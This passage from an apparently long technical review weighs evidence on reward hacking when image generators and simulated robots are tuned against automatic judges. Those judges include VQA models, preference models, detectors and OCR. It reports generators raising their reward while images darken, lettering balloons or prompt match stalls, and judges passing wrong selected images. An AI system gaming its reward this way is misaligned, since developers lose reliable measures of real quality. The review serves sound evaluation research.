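The evidence on counts and spatial relations is more systematic, though it comes from fixed test images. In *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling*, Su and colleagues gave each model one image with two captions, one right and one wrong, and checked whether it scored the right caption higher. Guessing would give 50% accuracy. The table shows accuracy on two tests of relations, such as whether one object is above another, and two tests of counting.

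| Model | Relations (CV-Bench) | Relations (WhatsUp) | Counting (CV-Bench) | Counting (CountBench) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 51.8% | 52.0% | 55.6% | 63.4% |
| HPSv2 | 48.9% | 50.0% | 56.2% | 79.9% |
| HPSv3 | 79.1% | 85.9% | 62.7% | 87.2% |
| VQAScore | 79.2% | 84.6% | 63.4% | 66.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 89.2% | 97.0% | 70.5% | 85.9% |

ImageReward and the two HPS models are preference models. VQAScore and Qwen2.5-VL-7B are used here as VQA judges, and their score is the probability of the answer "Yes".

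The two older preference models do no better than guessing on relations. They would score a picture with the cup on the wrong side of the plate about as high as a correct one. The VQA judges handle relations far better, but counting remains difficult for them. Even Qwen picks the wrong caption in nearly 30% of the counting pairs from CV-Bench.

HPSv3 is Qwen2.5-VL-7B with further training on human preferences. That training lowered its scores by about 10 points on each test of relations and 8 on one of the counting tests. Su and colleagues think the training pairs caused the drop. When people choose between two images for the same prompt, the images often differ in beauty as well as correctness, so a model can predict the choices by learning which images look attractive.

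They tested this idea by training two reward models on the same human preferences and giving one of them extra pairs in which only the caption changed, so the look of the image could not help it choose. Average accuracy across all their tests of visual understanding was 85.3% with the extra pairs and 78.4% without them. Accuracy on CV-Bench counting was 71.7% with them and 59.0% without, but accuracy on CV-Bench relations fell by about four points. The idea has much firmer support than the turtle or banana explanations because the researchers changed the suspected cause and measured the result.

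The paper also shows images from generators tuned on different reward models. One prompt asked for a two-dimensional vector logo on a white background, and the generator tuned on HPSv3 produced a photorealistic portrait on a black background. For "a photo of four stop signs", only the generator tuned on the new reward model drew four. The portrait is consistent with HPSv3 rewarding attractive, realistic faces, but a handful of images can't show how often each generator fails.

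Like AUROC, the accuracies in the table depend only on which score is higher, so they are not false-pass rates. A judge could score the correct caption higher and still accept both captions at a fixed threshold. The wrong captions also came from benchmark designers, whereas a tuned generator produces its own wrong images. Average accuracy does not show whether the judge's counting errors form a pattern that tuning could exploit.

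## Training runs in which the reward rises and other measures do not

A single image may fool a judge by chance, but chance is unlikely to explain a training score that climbs for thousands of steps while a second score stays flat. However, the second score usually either comes from another automatic judge, which can also be wrong, or measures something other than how well the image matches the prompt.

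### Tuning on a yes/no judge

*Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* describes the closest published experiment to tuning a generator with a VQA judge as the reward. Hong and colleagues tuned Janus-Pro-1B, a small open image generator, for about 3,000 steps with each of four rewards: HPS (a preference model), Grounding DINO (an object detector), the two combined, and ORM.

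Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built the outcome reward model (ORM) for best-of-N selection in *Can We Generate Images with CoT?* They gave a vision-language model with 7 billion parameters the prompt and the image and asked, "Does this image accurately represent the prompt?" They then fine-tuned the model on about 288,000 examples made with the generator Show-o. VQAScore uses nearly the same question, so ORM is effectively a VQA judge, but it was fine-tuned on images from a different generator from the one that Hong and colleagues tuned.

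In the ORM run, the ORM score rose steadily. VQAScore, PickScore (another preference model) and UnifiedReward (a vision-language model trained to score images) showed no consistent upward trend in this run or the other three. Scores for aesthetics and technical quality fell when the reward was ORM or the detector. Tuning on HPS raised the aesthetic score but lowered measures of prompt match, and most scores collapsed soon after step 1,200.

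Hong and colleagues conclude that each generator learned to increase its own reward without really improving. In the images they inspected, the generators tuned on ORM or the detector produced simpler scenes with the objects in the middle. All four settings produced malformed objects or bodies, such as bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head.

Their benchmark results fit this account less well. The table gives the scores for the ORM run and for a run that added a penalty for malformed objects.

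| Measure | Janus-Pro-1B before tuning | Tuned on ORM | Tuned on ORM and the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt match (WISE) | 0.242 | 0.321 | 0.334 |
| Realism (WISE) | 0.355 | 0.475 | 0.560 |
| Aesthetics (WISE) | 0.379 | 0.506 | 0.510 |
| Prompt match (LMM4LMM) | 0.506 | 0.542 | 0.550 |
| Faithfulness (EvalAlign) | 0.764 | 0.756 | 0.914 |

GPT-4o grades the images in WISE, and fine-tuned vision-language models grade those in the other two benchmarks. By these measures, tuning on ORM improved prompt match, realism and aesthetics, although a different model had scored aesthetics lower during training. Only faithfulness fell, by less than 0.01. The larger Janus-Pro-7B showed the same pattern with smaller gains. Its prompt match on WISE rose from 0.434 to 0.442.

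So whether the images improved depends on which second judge one trusts. GPT-4o may share some of ORM's errors because both are vision-language models, but so may the model behind VQAScore, for the same reason. The prompts also differ. WISE prompts often describe things indirectly (one refers to mooncakes as the traditional food of the Mid-Autumn Festival), so a higher WISE score partly reflects better use of general knowledge.

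It is also unclear whether tuning made malformed objects more common. Hong and colleagues tracked a score for freedom from such artifacts and found that none of the four rewards raised it meaningfully. Tuning therefore failed to remove the artifacts, but this does not show that it added any. A generator with only a billion parameters probably drew many malformed objects, such as bent rackets, before tuning, and GPT-4o rated the ORM-tuned images as considerably more realistic than the originals.

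### Whether a tie is a mistake

To test the rewards directly, Hong and colleagues assembled 202 pairs of images, with both images in a pair generated from the same prompt. Human annotators had marked one image in each pair as free of artifacts and the other as containing them. Each reward got 1 point when it scored the clean image higher, 0.5 for a tie and 0 when it scored the one with artifacts higher. The last column below excludes ties.

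| Reward | Clean image higher | Tie | Malformed image higher | Average | Clean image preferred, ties excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 0.53 | 53.5% |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 | 0.58 | 78.0% |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 0.56 | 73.6% |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 0.65 | 78.2% |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 0.80 | 80.5% |

Hong and colleagues propose a new reward, ArtifactReward. HPS and ORM have similar averages for different reasons. HPS scored one image higher in every pair, but was right only slightly more often than chance. ORM gave both images the same score in three-quarters of the pairs, and in the rest it was right almost as often as ArtifactReward.

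A tie may not be an error, because ORM is asked whether an image matches the prompt, and a wooden chair with a warped leg is still a wooden chair. For "rubber sole shoes and a wooden chair", ORM scored both images 1.0, which is correct if both show the shoes and the chair. The 14 pairs in which ORM scored the malformed image higher may not all be errors either. For a prompt that asked for a handbag to the left of a toaster, ORM scored the clean image 0.60 and the malformed one 1.0. This counts as an error here, but the malformed image may have shown the arrangement more clearly.

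Some artifacts make an image fail to match its prompt. A duplicated object changes the count, and an image of a man merged with a bear may contain neither. A high score for such an image would be a false pass. The pairs don't show how often this happened, because the labels record only whether an image contains artifacts. For "a photo of a bird above a scissors", ORM gave both images 0 and the detector gave both full marks, so at least one of them was wrong about each image, but the artifact labels don't show which. Labelling all 404 images for prompt match would take a few hours and would allow ORM's error rates to be measured.

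The pairs do establish that ORM largely fails to detect malformed objects. Under the reweighting formula, tuning doesn't change the relative probability of two images with the same score, so tuning on ORM would do little to make malformed objects rarer. They would become more common only if they came with something ORM rewards, such as an object drawn so large and plain that it is easy to recognise.

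### Adding a penalty for artifacts

ArtifactReward is another yes/no judge, but its question is about realism. Qwen2.5-VL-7B looks at the image and answers whether it contains unrealistic artifacts, and the score is

ArtifactReward = P("no") / (P("yes") + P("no"))

Hong and colleagues used about 200 labelled images to improve the wording of the question, without retraining the model. A program collected the images that the model misjudged with the current wording, had a language model explain the errors and propose new wordings, and kept the best ones for the next round. The final wording specifies what to look for, such as irregular lighting and blending errors, and excludes deliberate artistic styles. Its lead on the 202 pairs is unsurprising, since it is the only reward in the table built to make this distinction.

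The effect on training is better evidence. With ArtifactReward added to ORM, realism on WISE rose from 0.475 to 0.560 and faithfulness on EvalAlign from 0.756 to 0.914, while prompt match on WISE rose only from 0.321 to 0.334. We would expect this pattern if ORM's main weakness was in judging form. But the result can't rule out that ORM was also passing large numbers of images that plainly contradicted their prompts, because a penalty on artifacts would have had little effect on those errors, which would also fit the small gain in prompt match.

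Combining the penalty with HPS lowered the aesthetic score from 0.612 to 0.547, probably because the colours became less exaggerated. A generator trained on ArtifactReward can also learn to exploit its mistakes. ArtifactReward scored the malformed image higher in 39 of the 202 pairs before any generator had been tuned against it.

### Larger lettering and human votes

*GDRO* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied a narrower reward and had people compare the tuned images. It tuned the generator FLUX.1-dev to draw requested text. The judge was optical character recognition (OCR) software, which reads the lettering in an image, and the reward was the accuracy of the text it read. Training with Flow-GRPO raised the average score from 0.58 to 0.87 in 160 steps and to 0.95 in 400. As the score rose, the lettering grew until it crowded out the rest of the picture. In one case, a map became a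 giant banner and lost everything that had been on it.

Twenty-one people looked at 20 sets of four images. Each set had one image from the untuned generator, one from each of the two Flow-GRPO versions and one from a version tuned with GDRO, the method the paper introduces. The raters chose the best image for text accuracy, prompt match and general quality, or declared a tie among the three tuned versions.

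| Version | OCR score | Best text | Best prompt match | Best quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 0.58 | 1.9% | 26.7% | 33.1% |
| GDRO | 0.87 | 5.5% | 33.1% | 33.8% |
| Flow-GRPO, 160 steps | 0.87 | 3.8% | 16.9% | 17.9% |
| Flow-GRPO, 400 steps | 0.95 | 6.2% | 9.5% | 8.1% |
| Tie among tuned versions | – | 82.6% | 13.8% | 7.1% |

The version with the highest reward won the fewest votes for prompt match. The votes are stronger evidence than a disagreement between two models, though picking the best of four images doesn't show how many of them matched their prompts. The OCR software checks only the lettering, so an image can deserve full marks for its text and still lack the requested map. The reward was therefore incomplete but not necessarily wrong.

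The software did make some mistakes about text, but unexpectedly, it scored correct text too low. In one example, people could easily read the slanted lettering, but the software gave it 0.50. After tuning with Flow-GRPO, the generator made the lettering large and upright, and the score rose to 1.0. If such cases were common, tuning could raise the score by making correct text easier for the software to read. The true-pass rate would rise while the share of correct images stayed the same.

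Wang and colleagues take the 83% of ties on text accuracy as evidence that the tuned versions wrote equally accurate text despite their different OCR scores. The vote only weakly supports this. If the scores were exactly right and each miss made a whole text wrong, all three tuned versions would still be correct in at least 1 − 0.13 − 0.13 − 0.05 = 69% of sets, and in more if they failed on the same prompts. With only 20 sets, 83% ties would not be surprising even then.

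The study also shows that a second automatic judge can detect a decline later than people do. UnifiedReward's score for prompt match, on a scale from 1 to 5, was 3.26 for the untuned generator, 3.29 after 160 steps of tuning and 3.12 after 400. At 160 steps, the score was slightly higher for the tuned version, but the raters already chose the untuned one more often.

When the same team tuned FLUX.1-dev on GenEval's detector judge, the images lost detail and came to look like flat drawings. UnifiedReward's style score fell from 3.24 to 3.09, but its score for prompt match rose from 3.30 to 3.45. Wang and colleagues point out that GenEval prompts name only objects and their attributes, so there is no other detail to get wrong. A flat drawing of two trains still matches a prompt for two trains, so the images may well have become uglier while following their prompts more accurately.

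### Darker images with better scores

*Pref-GRPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) used UnifiedReward as the reward itself to tune FLUX.1-dev on 5,000 prompts, with eight images per prompt. The reward rose throughout, but the images drifted towards an unnaturally dark style. In a similar run with HPSv2 as the reward, the reward also kept rising, but the images became badly over-saturated and their quality collapsed at around step 160.

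The darkening is easy to see in the pictures but does not show up in the other scores. The table compares the two tuned generators with the original.

| Measure | FLUX.1-dev | Tuned on UnifiedReward | Tuned on HPSv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt match (UniGenBench) | 61.30 | 63.62 | 58.77 |
| Prompt match (GenEval) | 62.92 | 67.28 | 59.31 |
| PickScore | 22.42 | 22.88 | 22.62 |
| Aesthetic score | 6.13 | 6.31 | 6.20 |

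UniGenBench uses Gemini 2.5 Pro as its judge, which agreed with the majority of five human annotators on 83% of 400 checks, so a two-point gain there is weak evidence on its own. But the score from GenEval's detector-based judge also rose. There is therefore no sign that prompt match got worse in the UnifiedReward run, although the images got darker. In the HPSv2 run, prompt match appears to have worsened, and anyone tracking only the rising aesthetic score would have missed both that loss and the over-saturation.

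Wang and colleagues blame the training formula as well as the judge. Flow-GRPO rescales the scores within each group, so a difference too small to be meaningful can affect the generator's training as much as a large one. Scores of 0.80, 0.80, 0.80 and 0.81 become −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 and +1.73, as do scores of 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.9.

To test this, they kept UnifiedReward but replaced each image's score with its win rate, the share of other images in its group that it outscored. Much of the darkening went away. The average UnifiedReward score reached 3.20, compared with 3.14 when they trained on the scores directly, so the dark style wasn't necessary for a high score. The same judge can evidently do more or less damage depending on how training uses its scores.

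The control only partly supports the explanation. Win rates also amplify tiny differences, because the best of eight nearly equal images still gets a win rate of 1. But they discard the size of the gaps between images, which matters when one image scores far above or below the rest, and this may explain the improvement instead.

Two other reports describe similar drift without much detail. In *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (2026), the training reward and PickScore rose together at first, and then PickScore stalled or fell. The generator sometimes added people the prompt hadn't mentioned. A VQA judge could miss an extra person if its questions cover only the things in the prompt. *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026) gives the example of an image that earned a high reward after 500 steps of tuning on HPSv3 but broke specific requirements of its prompt.

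### A robot task with a known outcome

In a simulator, a program can check whether a robot finished its task without relying on a second judge. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot to pick up a nut and place it on a peg. The vision-language model Qwen3-VL-8B gave a reward of 1 or 0 at every time step based on the video. Over five training runs, the robot's reward kept rising, but it never completed the task.

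The judge was poor from the start. On clips cut from three successful demonstrations, it passed 5.3% of those in which the task was unfinished and 0.6% of those in which it was complete, so a pass was evidence that the task was unfinished. In the earlier formula for the ceiling on repeated selection, these rates multiply the odds of success by 0.006 / 0.053, or about 0.11. The reward and the outcome could therefore diverge even if training found no new weakness in the judge.

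The case therefore demonstrates false passes clearly but is a poor guide to image generators, whose judges usually start out much better than chance. It also shows that a low false-pass rate gives no protection if the true-pass rate is even lower. Gumbsch and colleagues reworded the instruction until the judge passed none of the unfinished clips and 15% of the finished ones. In their main experiments, where rewards came only at the end of each attempt, robots trained with reworded instructions succeeded considerably more often.

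### What a gap between two curves proves

The share of images a judge passes depends on the share that are correct, how often the judge passes correct images and how often it passes wrong ones. Suppose two judges assess prompt match on the same images, and each passes correct images more often than wrong ones. If neither judge's error rates changed during training, any change in the share of correct images would move both pass rates in the same direction. So if one pass rate clearly rises while the other falls, at least one judge's error rates must have changed. The same reasoning applies to average scores.

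The curves can't show which judge's accuracy changed. In the invented example below, the judge used for training goes from passing 50% of images to 80%, while a second judge passes 50% throughout.

| | Before tuning | After, explanation A | After, explanation B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct images | 50% | 50% | 87.5% |
| Training judge, true-pass and false-pass rates | 90%, 10% | 95%, 65% | 90%, 10% |
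| Second judge, true-pass and false-pass rates | 90%, 10% | 90%, 10% | 56%, 10% |
| Passed by the training judge | 50% | 80% | 80% |
| Passed by the second judge | 50% | 50% | 50% |

In explanation A, the generator has learned only to fool the judge it was tuned against. In explanation B, it has improved greatly, but the second judge marks many of its correct images as wrong, perhaps because they are now dark or look like flat drawings. Only human labels on the tuned generator's images can show which explanation is right.

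A flat curve is weaker evidence than a falling one. If the second judge passed 55% of correct images and 45% of wrong ones, the improvement in explanation B would raise its pass rate by less than four points, which noise could hide. Hong and colleagues report that VQAScore lacks a consistent upward trend, not that it falls, so their ORM run could reflect many false passes, a real improvement that VQAScore did not detect, or some of each. The drop in aesthetics in the same run does not help decide between these explanations, because a correct image can be ugly.

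Even when the reward and the success rate rise together, the judge may be rewarding some failures. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained simulated robots to open the middle one of several drawers, using a reward model that scores video of each attempt. According to the simulator's record of what happened, success rose from 17.2% to 27.4% of attempts, but failures in which the robot opened a different drawer also rose, from 14.1% to 25.0%. Training on the simulator's own record of progress instead raised success slightly more and left wrong-drawer failures almost unchanged.

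Wrong-drawer failures rose from 17% to 34% of all failures, the same shift described earlier for misleading images. The judge had looked reliable beforehand, with an AUROC of 0.850 for separating successes from failures, because most failures barely moved any drawer and were easy to score low. Its AUROC for separating successes from wrong-drawer failures alone was 0.539.

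## Human-labelled comparisons of tuned, selected and ordinary images

Bhatnagar (2026), in *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?*, collected human labels for images from a tuned generator and for images that a picker had selected from the generator's base version. The aim was to find how many base images a picker must choose from to match one tuned image. The answer changed with the judge, which made the judges' errors important.

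### Design of the study

The base generator was Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. The tuned generator was its public Flow-GRPO version, trained on GenEval's detector judge with a small KL penalty. Bhatnagar tested both on 398 new prompts in GenEval's style. Of these, 258 use objects that GenEval's detector can detect, but in harder combinations, such as "a photo of three books and four bottles". The other 140 use everyday objects that it can't detect, such as a crown or a sunflower.

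For each prompt, the picker, a vision-language model called InternVL3.5-8B, chose one of 16 base images after scoring each by the probability of "yes" to VQAScore's question. These are the "selected images" below. The tuned generator supplied one random image per prompt.

The VQA judge, Qwen3-VL-8B, answered separate questions about objects, colours, counts and positions. The detector judge used GenEval's rules and colour classifier, but it found objects with OWLv2, a detector that was not used in the tuning.

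Before generating any test images, Bhatnagar recorded the picker, the 16-image budget, the detector judge's thresholds and a single main test in a time-stamped plan in a private repository. The main test counted an image as correct only if both judges passed it. Selected images scored 9.3 percentage points lower than tuned ones. The result was almost the same with the detector judge alone, but with the VQA judge alone the selected images scored 2.0 points higher.

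Bhatnagar then decided to have people label both images for every prompt. This first check was exploratory, although most of the labels were collected after the analysis plan was written. That plan included the judges' pass rates on correct and wrong images. A second check used a new random draw of images and was planned before the draw. Its one planned test measured the gap between selected and tuned images in people's labels. Bhatnagar later added more judges without a plan.

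The images were labelled by three people who had not helped design the study and did not know its hypotheses. The screen listed statements such as "the laptop is left of the pizza", and an image was correct only if all its statements were true. The screen did not show which generator had made the image. One labeller tried to guess the generator for 48 images and was right for only 20. The two main labellers agreed on 98 of the 100 images that both judged in the first check. The second check was not fully independent of the first, because 140 of its 398 selected images were also in the first.

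### The judges' errors

In the first check, people accepted 70.4% of the selected images and 75.9% of the tuned ones. In the second, they accepted 71.1% and 77.6%. The table shows how often each judge passed images that people had called wrong and images they had called correct. Each cell gives the rate for the first check, then the second.

| Judge | Wrong selected images passed | Wrong tuned images passed | Correct selected images passed | Correct tuned images passed |
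|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B (VQA) | 34.7%, 40.9% | 18.8%, 6.7% | 95.0%, 93.3% | 95.0%, 94.2% |
| Idefics3-8B (VQA) | 32.2%, 35.7% | 17.7%, 10.1% | 86.4%, 85.9% | 92.1%, 90.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B (VQA) | 33.1%, 35.7% | 14.6%, 7.9% | 90.7%, 89.8% | 94.4%, 94.2% |
| Detector judge | 13.6%, 16.5% | 9.4%, 6.7% | 78.9%, 75.6% | 89.7%, 86.7% |

All three VQA judges passed about a third or more of the wrong selected images, and far fewer of the wrong tuned ones. This error was not limited to judges related to the picker. Qwen3-VL-8B might share the picker's weaknesses because both contain a Qwen3 language model, but Idefics3 comes from another group and uses a Llama language model. The larger Qwen judge did little better. The pass threshold did not explain the error either. When Bhatnagar raised it from 0.5 to 0.82 in the second check, Qwen3-VL-8B still passed 40.0% of the wrong selected images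 and 5.6% of the wrong tuned ones.

The rates for tuned images are rough because people found few of those images wrong. Qwen3-VL-8B passed 18 of the 96 wrong images in the first check and 6 of 89 in the second, a bigger change than chance would usually produce. The direction of the difference between selected and tuned images is much better established than its size.

The detector judge erred mainly by rejecting correct images, and it did so about twice as often for selected images as for tuned ones.

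### How the errors distort the gap

The published percentages for the first check can be turned back into counts of images, out of 398 of each kind.

| | Selected images | Tuned images | Gap (selected minus tuned) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct according to people | 280 | 302 | −5.5 points |
| VQA judge: wrong images passed | 41 | 18 | |
| VQA judge: correct images failed | 14 | 15 | |
| VQA judge: all images passed | 307 | 305 | +0.5 points |
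| Detector judge: wrong images passed | 16 | 9 | |
| Detector judge: correct images failed | 59 | 31 | |
| Detector judge: all images passed | 237 | 280 | −10.8 points |

The VQA judge passed 27 more of the selected images than human labellers did, but only 3 more of the tuned images, which erased the tuned generator's lead. The detector judge passed 43 too few selected images and 22 too few tuned ones, which nearly doubled the lead. A developer with only the VQA judge would have concluded that best-of-16 selection was as good as tuning.

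The second check had the same pattern. The gap was −6.5 points according to people, −10.3 according to the detector judge and +3.5 according to the VQA judge. Averaged over both checks, the VQA judge shifted the gap by 8.0 points in favour of the selected images (95% interval 4.6 to 11.6), and the detector judge shifted it by 4.5 points in favour of the tuned ones (0.6 to 8.4). In the first check, only the VQA judge's difference from people remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

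A judge can mismeasure the gap between two generators' scores even without best-of-N selection. *Verifier Choice is a Benchmark Design Variable* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared two released generators on counting prompts. People scored FLUX.2-dev 25.4 points below Qwen-Image-2512. The automatic judge that agreed best with people on individual images measured a gap of 16.3 points. Another judge's overall average was within 3 points of the human figure, but it measured a gap of only 0.4 points. A wrong gap between two generators therefore doesn't by itself show that optimization caused the errors.

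### Agreement on the two sets

Each judge's agreement with people can also be calculated from Bhatnagar's percentages. In the first check, for example, the VQA judge passed 266 selected images that people labelled correct and failed 77 that they labelled wrong, so it agreed with them on 343 of 398 images (86%). The table also lists the AUROC of the pass/fail verdicts.

| | Selected, first check | Tuned, first check | Selected, second check | Tuned, second check |
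|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQA judge, agreement | 86% | 92% | 83% | 94% |
| Detector judge, agreement | 81% | 90% | 78% | 88% |
| VQA judge, AUROC | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.94 |
| Detector judge, AUROC | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.90 |

Both judges were more accurate on the tuned images than on the selected ones. The generator was tuned on a detector's reward, so training never rewarded it for fooling a VQA model. Each selected image, however, had the highest VQA model score of 16 images, so selection favoured images that exploit that kind of judge. The result is therefore no reassurance for a developer who tunes on a VQA reward.

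The comparison also has no neutral baseline. The selected images come from the base generator, and the tuned ones come from a generator that has different weights and makes different mistakes. A judge could be less accurate on both sets than on ordinary images from the base generator, and the table would not show it.

### Different mistakes on different prompts

The wrong selected images and the wrong tuned images tended to come from different types of prompt. In the first check, 40 of the 118 wrong selected images came from the 79 prompts that specify a position, such as "a photo of a green laptop left of a pink pizza", compared with 11 of the 96 wrong tuned images. About half of the wrong tuned images (49) came from the 60 prompts that specify exact counts of two kinds of object. The tuned generator's training prompts had specified a count for only one kind at a time, and people accepted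 18% of its attempts at two.

Prompts about positions account for much of the VQA judge's error in measuring the gap between the tuned generator and the picker. On those 79 prompts, people found 29 more correct images from the tuned generator than from the picker, but the judge found only 5 more. This difference of 24 images equals the judge's entire error in the first check. In the second check, position prompts account for 23 images of its 40-image error.

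One explanation is that VQA judges often misread positions, whichever generator made the image, and that the base generator makes more positioning mistakes. The other is that the picker may have selected the wrong layouts that VQA models misread. The second explanation is more likely because the older Qwen2.5-VL-7B did well on spatial relations in the caption tests described earlier. However, those tests never required it to reject a wrong image outright.

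*Calibrate What You SHIP* (Yin, Mao and colleagues, 2026) provides further evidence on selection by comparing thresholds for a single system. The system used the generator FLUX to draw 16 images per prompt and released a selected image only if its score passed a threshold. With a threshold calibrated on individual candidates, an independent target judge rejected 31.0% of the released images. Calibrating the threshold on the images actually released cut this to 16.2%. The target judge was apparently another model, so these figures are not human error rates.

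### Ordinary images from the base generator

Bhatnagar's study includes a small human-labelled baseline from 80 prompts, labelled before the first full check. It gives errors only for the two judges combined, where an image passes only if both judges pass it. On random base images, the combined judge passed 78% of the correct ones, and 97% of the images it passed were correct. Since 46 of the 80 images were correct, this works out to 36 correct images and 1 wrong image passed.

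The next table compares this baseline with the larger checks. In the third check, people labelled new tuned images and base images selected using the judges. For each prompt, a program took the first of 8 base images that both judges passed, or the first of the 8 if none passed both.

| Images | Wrong images | Wrong images passed | False-pass rate | True-pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random base images, 80 prompts | 34 | 1 | 3% | 78% |
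| Selected by the VQA picker, first check | 118 | 13 | 11% | 78% |
| Chosen by the two judges, third check | 120 | 23 | 19% | 90% |
| Tuned, first check | 96 | 7 | 7% | 87% |
| Tuned, third check | 83 | 3 | 4% | 83% |

The false-pass rate is lowest for ordinary images and highest for images the judges selected, which is consistent with the selection argument. However, the baseline is too small to support a firm conclusion, because one error in 34 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from near zero to about 15%. On the same 80 prompts, the combined judge passed 1 of 20 wrong selected images and none of 19 wrong tuned ones, so those prompts alone show no clear difference. Those prompts also included a larger share of the prompts with new objects, which were easier.

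When the judges chose the image, people rejected about 8% of the passing images overall and about one in five of those for position prompts. Part of the reason is how the images were sampled. Most random images that pass come from easy prompts, where nearly every image is correct. Taking one passing image from each prompt gives more weight to hard prompts, where correct images are rare and a larger share of the passes are mistakes.

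In the third check, people labelled one random base image for each of the 398 prompts and accepted 58.0% of the images. These labels could provide a better baseline, but Bhatnagar does not report how often each judge passed the correct and wrong images in that set. Those two rates for Qwen3-VL-8B would show whether selection had made this judge less reliable and whether tuning on the detector had any side effect on it.

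Bhatnagar set the detector judge's thresholds on 240 hand-labelled images from separate prompts, where the judge passed 84% of the correct images and 4% of the wrong ones. In the two main checks, it passed 14% and 17% of the wrong selected images, and 9% and 7% of the wrong tuned ones. Some increase over 4% was likely even without optimization, because the thresholds had been chosen to suit the 240 images and the main checks used different prompts.

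### The judge used for tuning

Bhatnagar also ran the GenEval reward, the judge used to train the generator, on images for the 258 prompts whose objects GenEval covers. It passed 8 of the 91 wrong tuned images (8.8%) in the first check and 3 of the 86 (3.5%) in the second. It passed a larger share of the wrong selected images, 13.2% and 18.3%.

These false-pass rates are low for a judge on images from a generator tuned against it, and far below the 62% in the earlier worked example, where the mistakes that the judge catches became rare. In this case, more than half of the wrong tuned images came from prompts with two counts, which the generator had never been trained on and where it often failed in ways the detector could catch. The false-pass rate could be much higher on the prompts used in training. The KL penalty may also have kept the rate low. Without the reward's error rates on random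 base images, there is no way to tell whether 8.8% is a rise or a fall.

The reward passed 85.6% of the correct tuned images in the first check but only 61.8% of the correct selected ones. GenEval's official code, which uses the same detector and colour classifier, passed 83.8% and 70.4% respectively.

Bhatnagar traced most of this unevenness in the separate detector judge to colours. On prompts that mention a colour, that judge passed 81.8% of the correct tuned images and 60.7% of the correct selected ones in the first check. On all other prompts, the difference was about 5 points. The tuned generator's objects were smaller on average (17% of the image, against 30%), and larger objects are easier to detect, so object size can't explain the unevenness.

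To test whether the shared colour classifier caused the difference between tuned and selected images, Bhatnagar replaced it with SigLIP, a model trained elsewhere. On colour prompts, the difference fell from 22.8 to 20.6 points in the first check and from 23.1 to 12.6 in the second, so that classifier explains at most part of the effect. The tuned generator may have learned to draw colours that are easy to recognise with any check of this type, much as the generator tuned on text-reading software learned to draw large, upright letters. Such a change would make the tuned generator look better in comparisons even if the judge passed no more wrong images than before.

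### How much of the gain was real

Bhatnagar also compared the size of the improvement under different judges. On the prompts with known objects, the log-odds of a correct image (the logarithm of the ratio of correct to wrong images) rose by 2.23 under the GenEval reward, which means the ratio grew about 9-fold. When the VQA judge and the detector judge both had to pass an image, the log-odds rose by 1.90 and the ratio grew about 7-fold. About 85% of the log-odds gain therefore carried over to judges not used to train the generator.

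The remaining 15% may include wrong images that the reward passed or correct images that the other judges failed, so it doesn't measure false passes. The 85% is only partly independent confirmation, because the detector judge shares the reward's rules and colour classifier. In the third check, which is more direct, people accepted 58.0% of the random base images and 79.1% of the tuned ones, a gain of 21 points. The combined judge, averaged over all the stored images, measured a gain of 27 points, from 41.2% to 68.0%. Most of the improvement was real, but the judges overstated it, partly because they wrongly rejected more of the base generator's correct images than of the tuned generator's.

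Bhatnagar also tested a public version of the generator tuned on the same reward without a KL penalty, but nobody labelled its images. The combined judge passed 58.1% of them, compared with 68.5% for the version with the penalty. The detector judge's pass rate fell by 6.7 points and the VQA judge's by 9.7. If training without the penalty had taught the generator to fool detectors, the detector judge's rate should have fallen less than the VQA judge's, and it did, but only slightly. The two training runs may also have differed in other ways, such as length.

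Tuning can make a generator produce fewer images that pass because of a flaw in the benchmark. GenEval's official rule accepts an image with at least the requested number of each object, so images with too many can pass. *What Does RL Post-Training Teach Text-to-Image Models?* (2026) reports surplus objects in 13% of the base generator's images but in under 3% of those from each version tuned on GenEval. A detector, not people, counted the objects. The training reward deducts points for surplus objects, so the generator learned to avoid them. A grader whose flaws differ from the reward's may therefore be more accurate on images from a tuned generator than on those from the base generator.

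### Edited images and a smaller human study

Self-correction is another way to optimize images. A vision-language model, called the critic, finds the mistake in an image and writes an instruction for an image editor to carry out. In *LEDGE*, Agarwal, Gangrade and colleagues (2026) trained a critic on labels derived from GenEval's detector and left the generator and editor unchanged. Under GenEval's judge, the trained critic repaired 420 failed images from Stable Diffusion 1.5 and spoiled 18 good ones, while the untrained critic repaired 226 and spoiled 23. Training therefore increased the net gain by 9.0 percentage points across the 2,212 images.

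One person, who didn't know which method had produced an image, then checked a sample of the repairs. In a sample of 40 per critic, the person confirmed 60% of the trained critic's repairs and 80% of the untrained critic's. Agarwal and colleagues used these rates to correct the totals:

trained critic: 420 × 0.60 − 18 = 234

untrained critic: 226 × 0.80 − 23 = 158

The advantage of the critic trained on the detector's verdicts shrinks to 76 images, or 3.4 points, which is little more than a third of the measured gain. The difference between 60% and 80% could be due to chance (p = 0.09), and the calculation assumes that the detector's count of spoiled images is correct.

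An earlier, larger check confirmed 72 of 100 repairs on Stable Diffusion 1.5. Half of the 100 were the trained critic's, and half were made with ideal instructions derived from the detector's own verdicts. On the stronger generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, the person confirmed 58 of 60 repairs. The critic was not trained on that generator's images, yet a much larger share of its repairs there were confirmed, so image quality probably matters as well as the pressure from the judge.

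The person rejected 28 of the 100 repairs, so 28% of the images that passed were wrong. A false-pass rate is instead the share of wrong images that pass, and calculating it would also have required the person to label edited images that still failed. Repairs are also a biased sample of a judge's verdicts, because an image counts as repaired only if its verdict changed from fail to pass. Even a judge with purely random errors would make some images look repaired.

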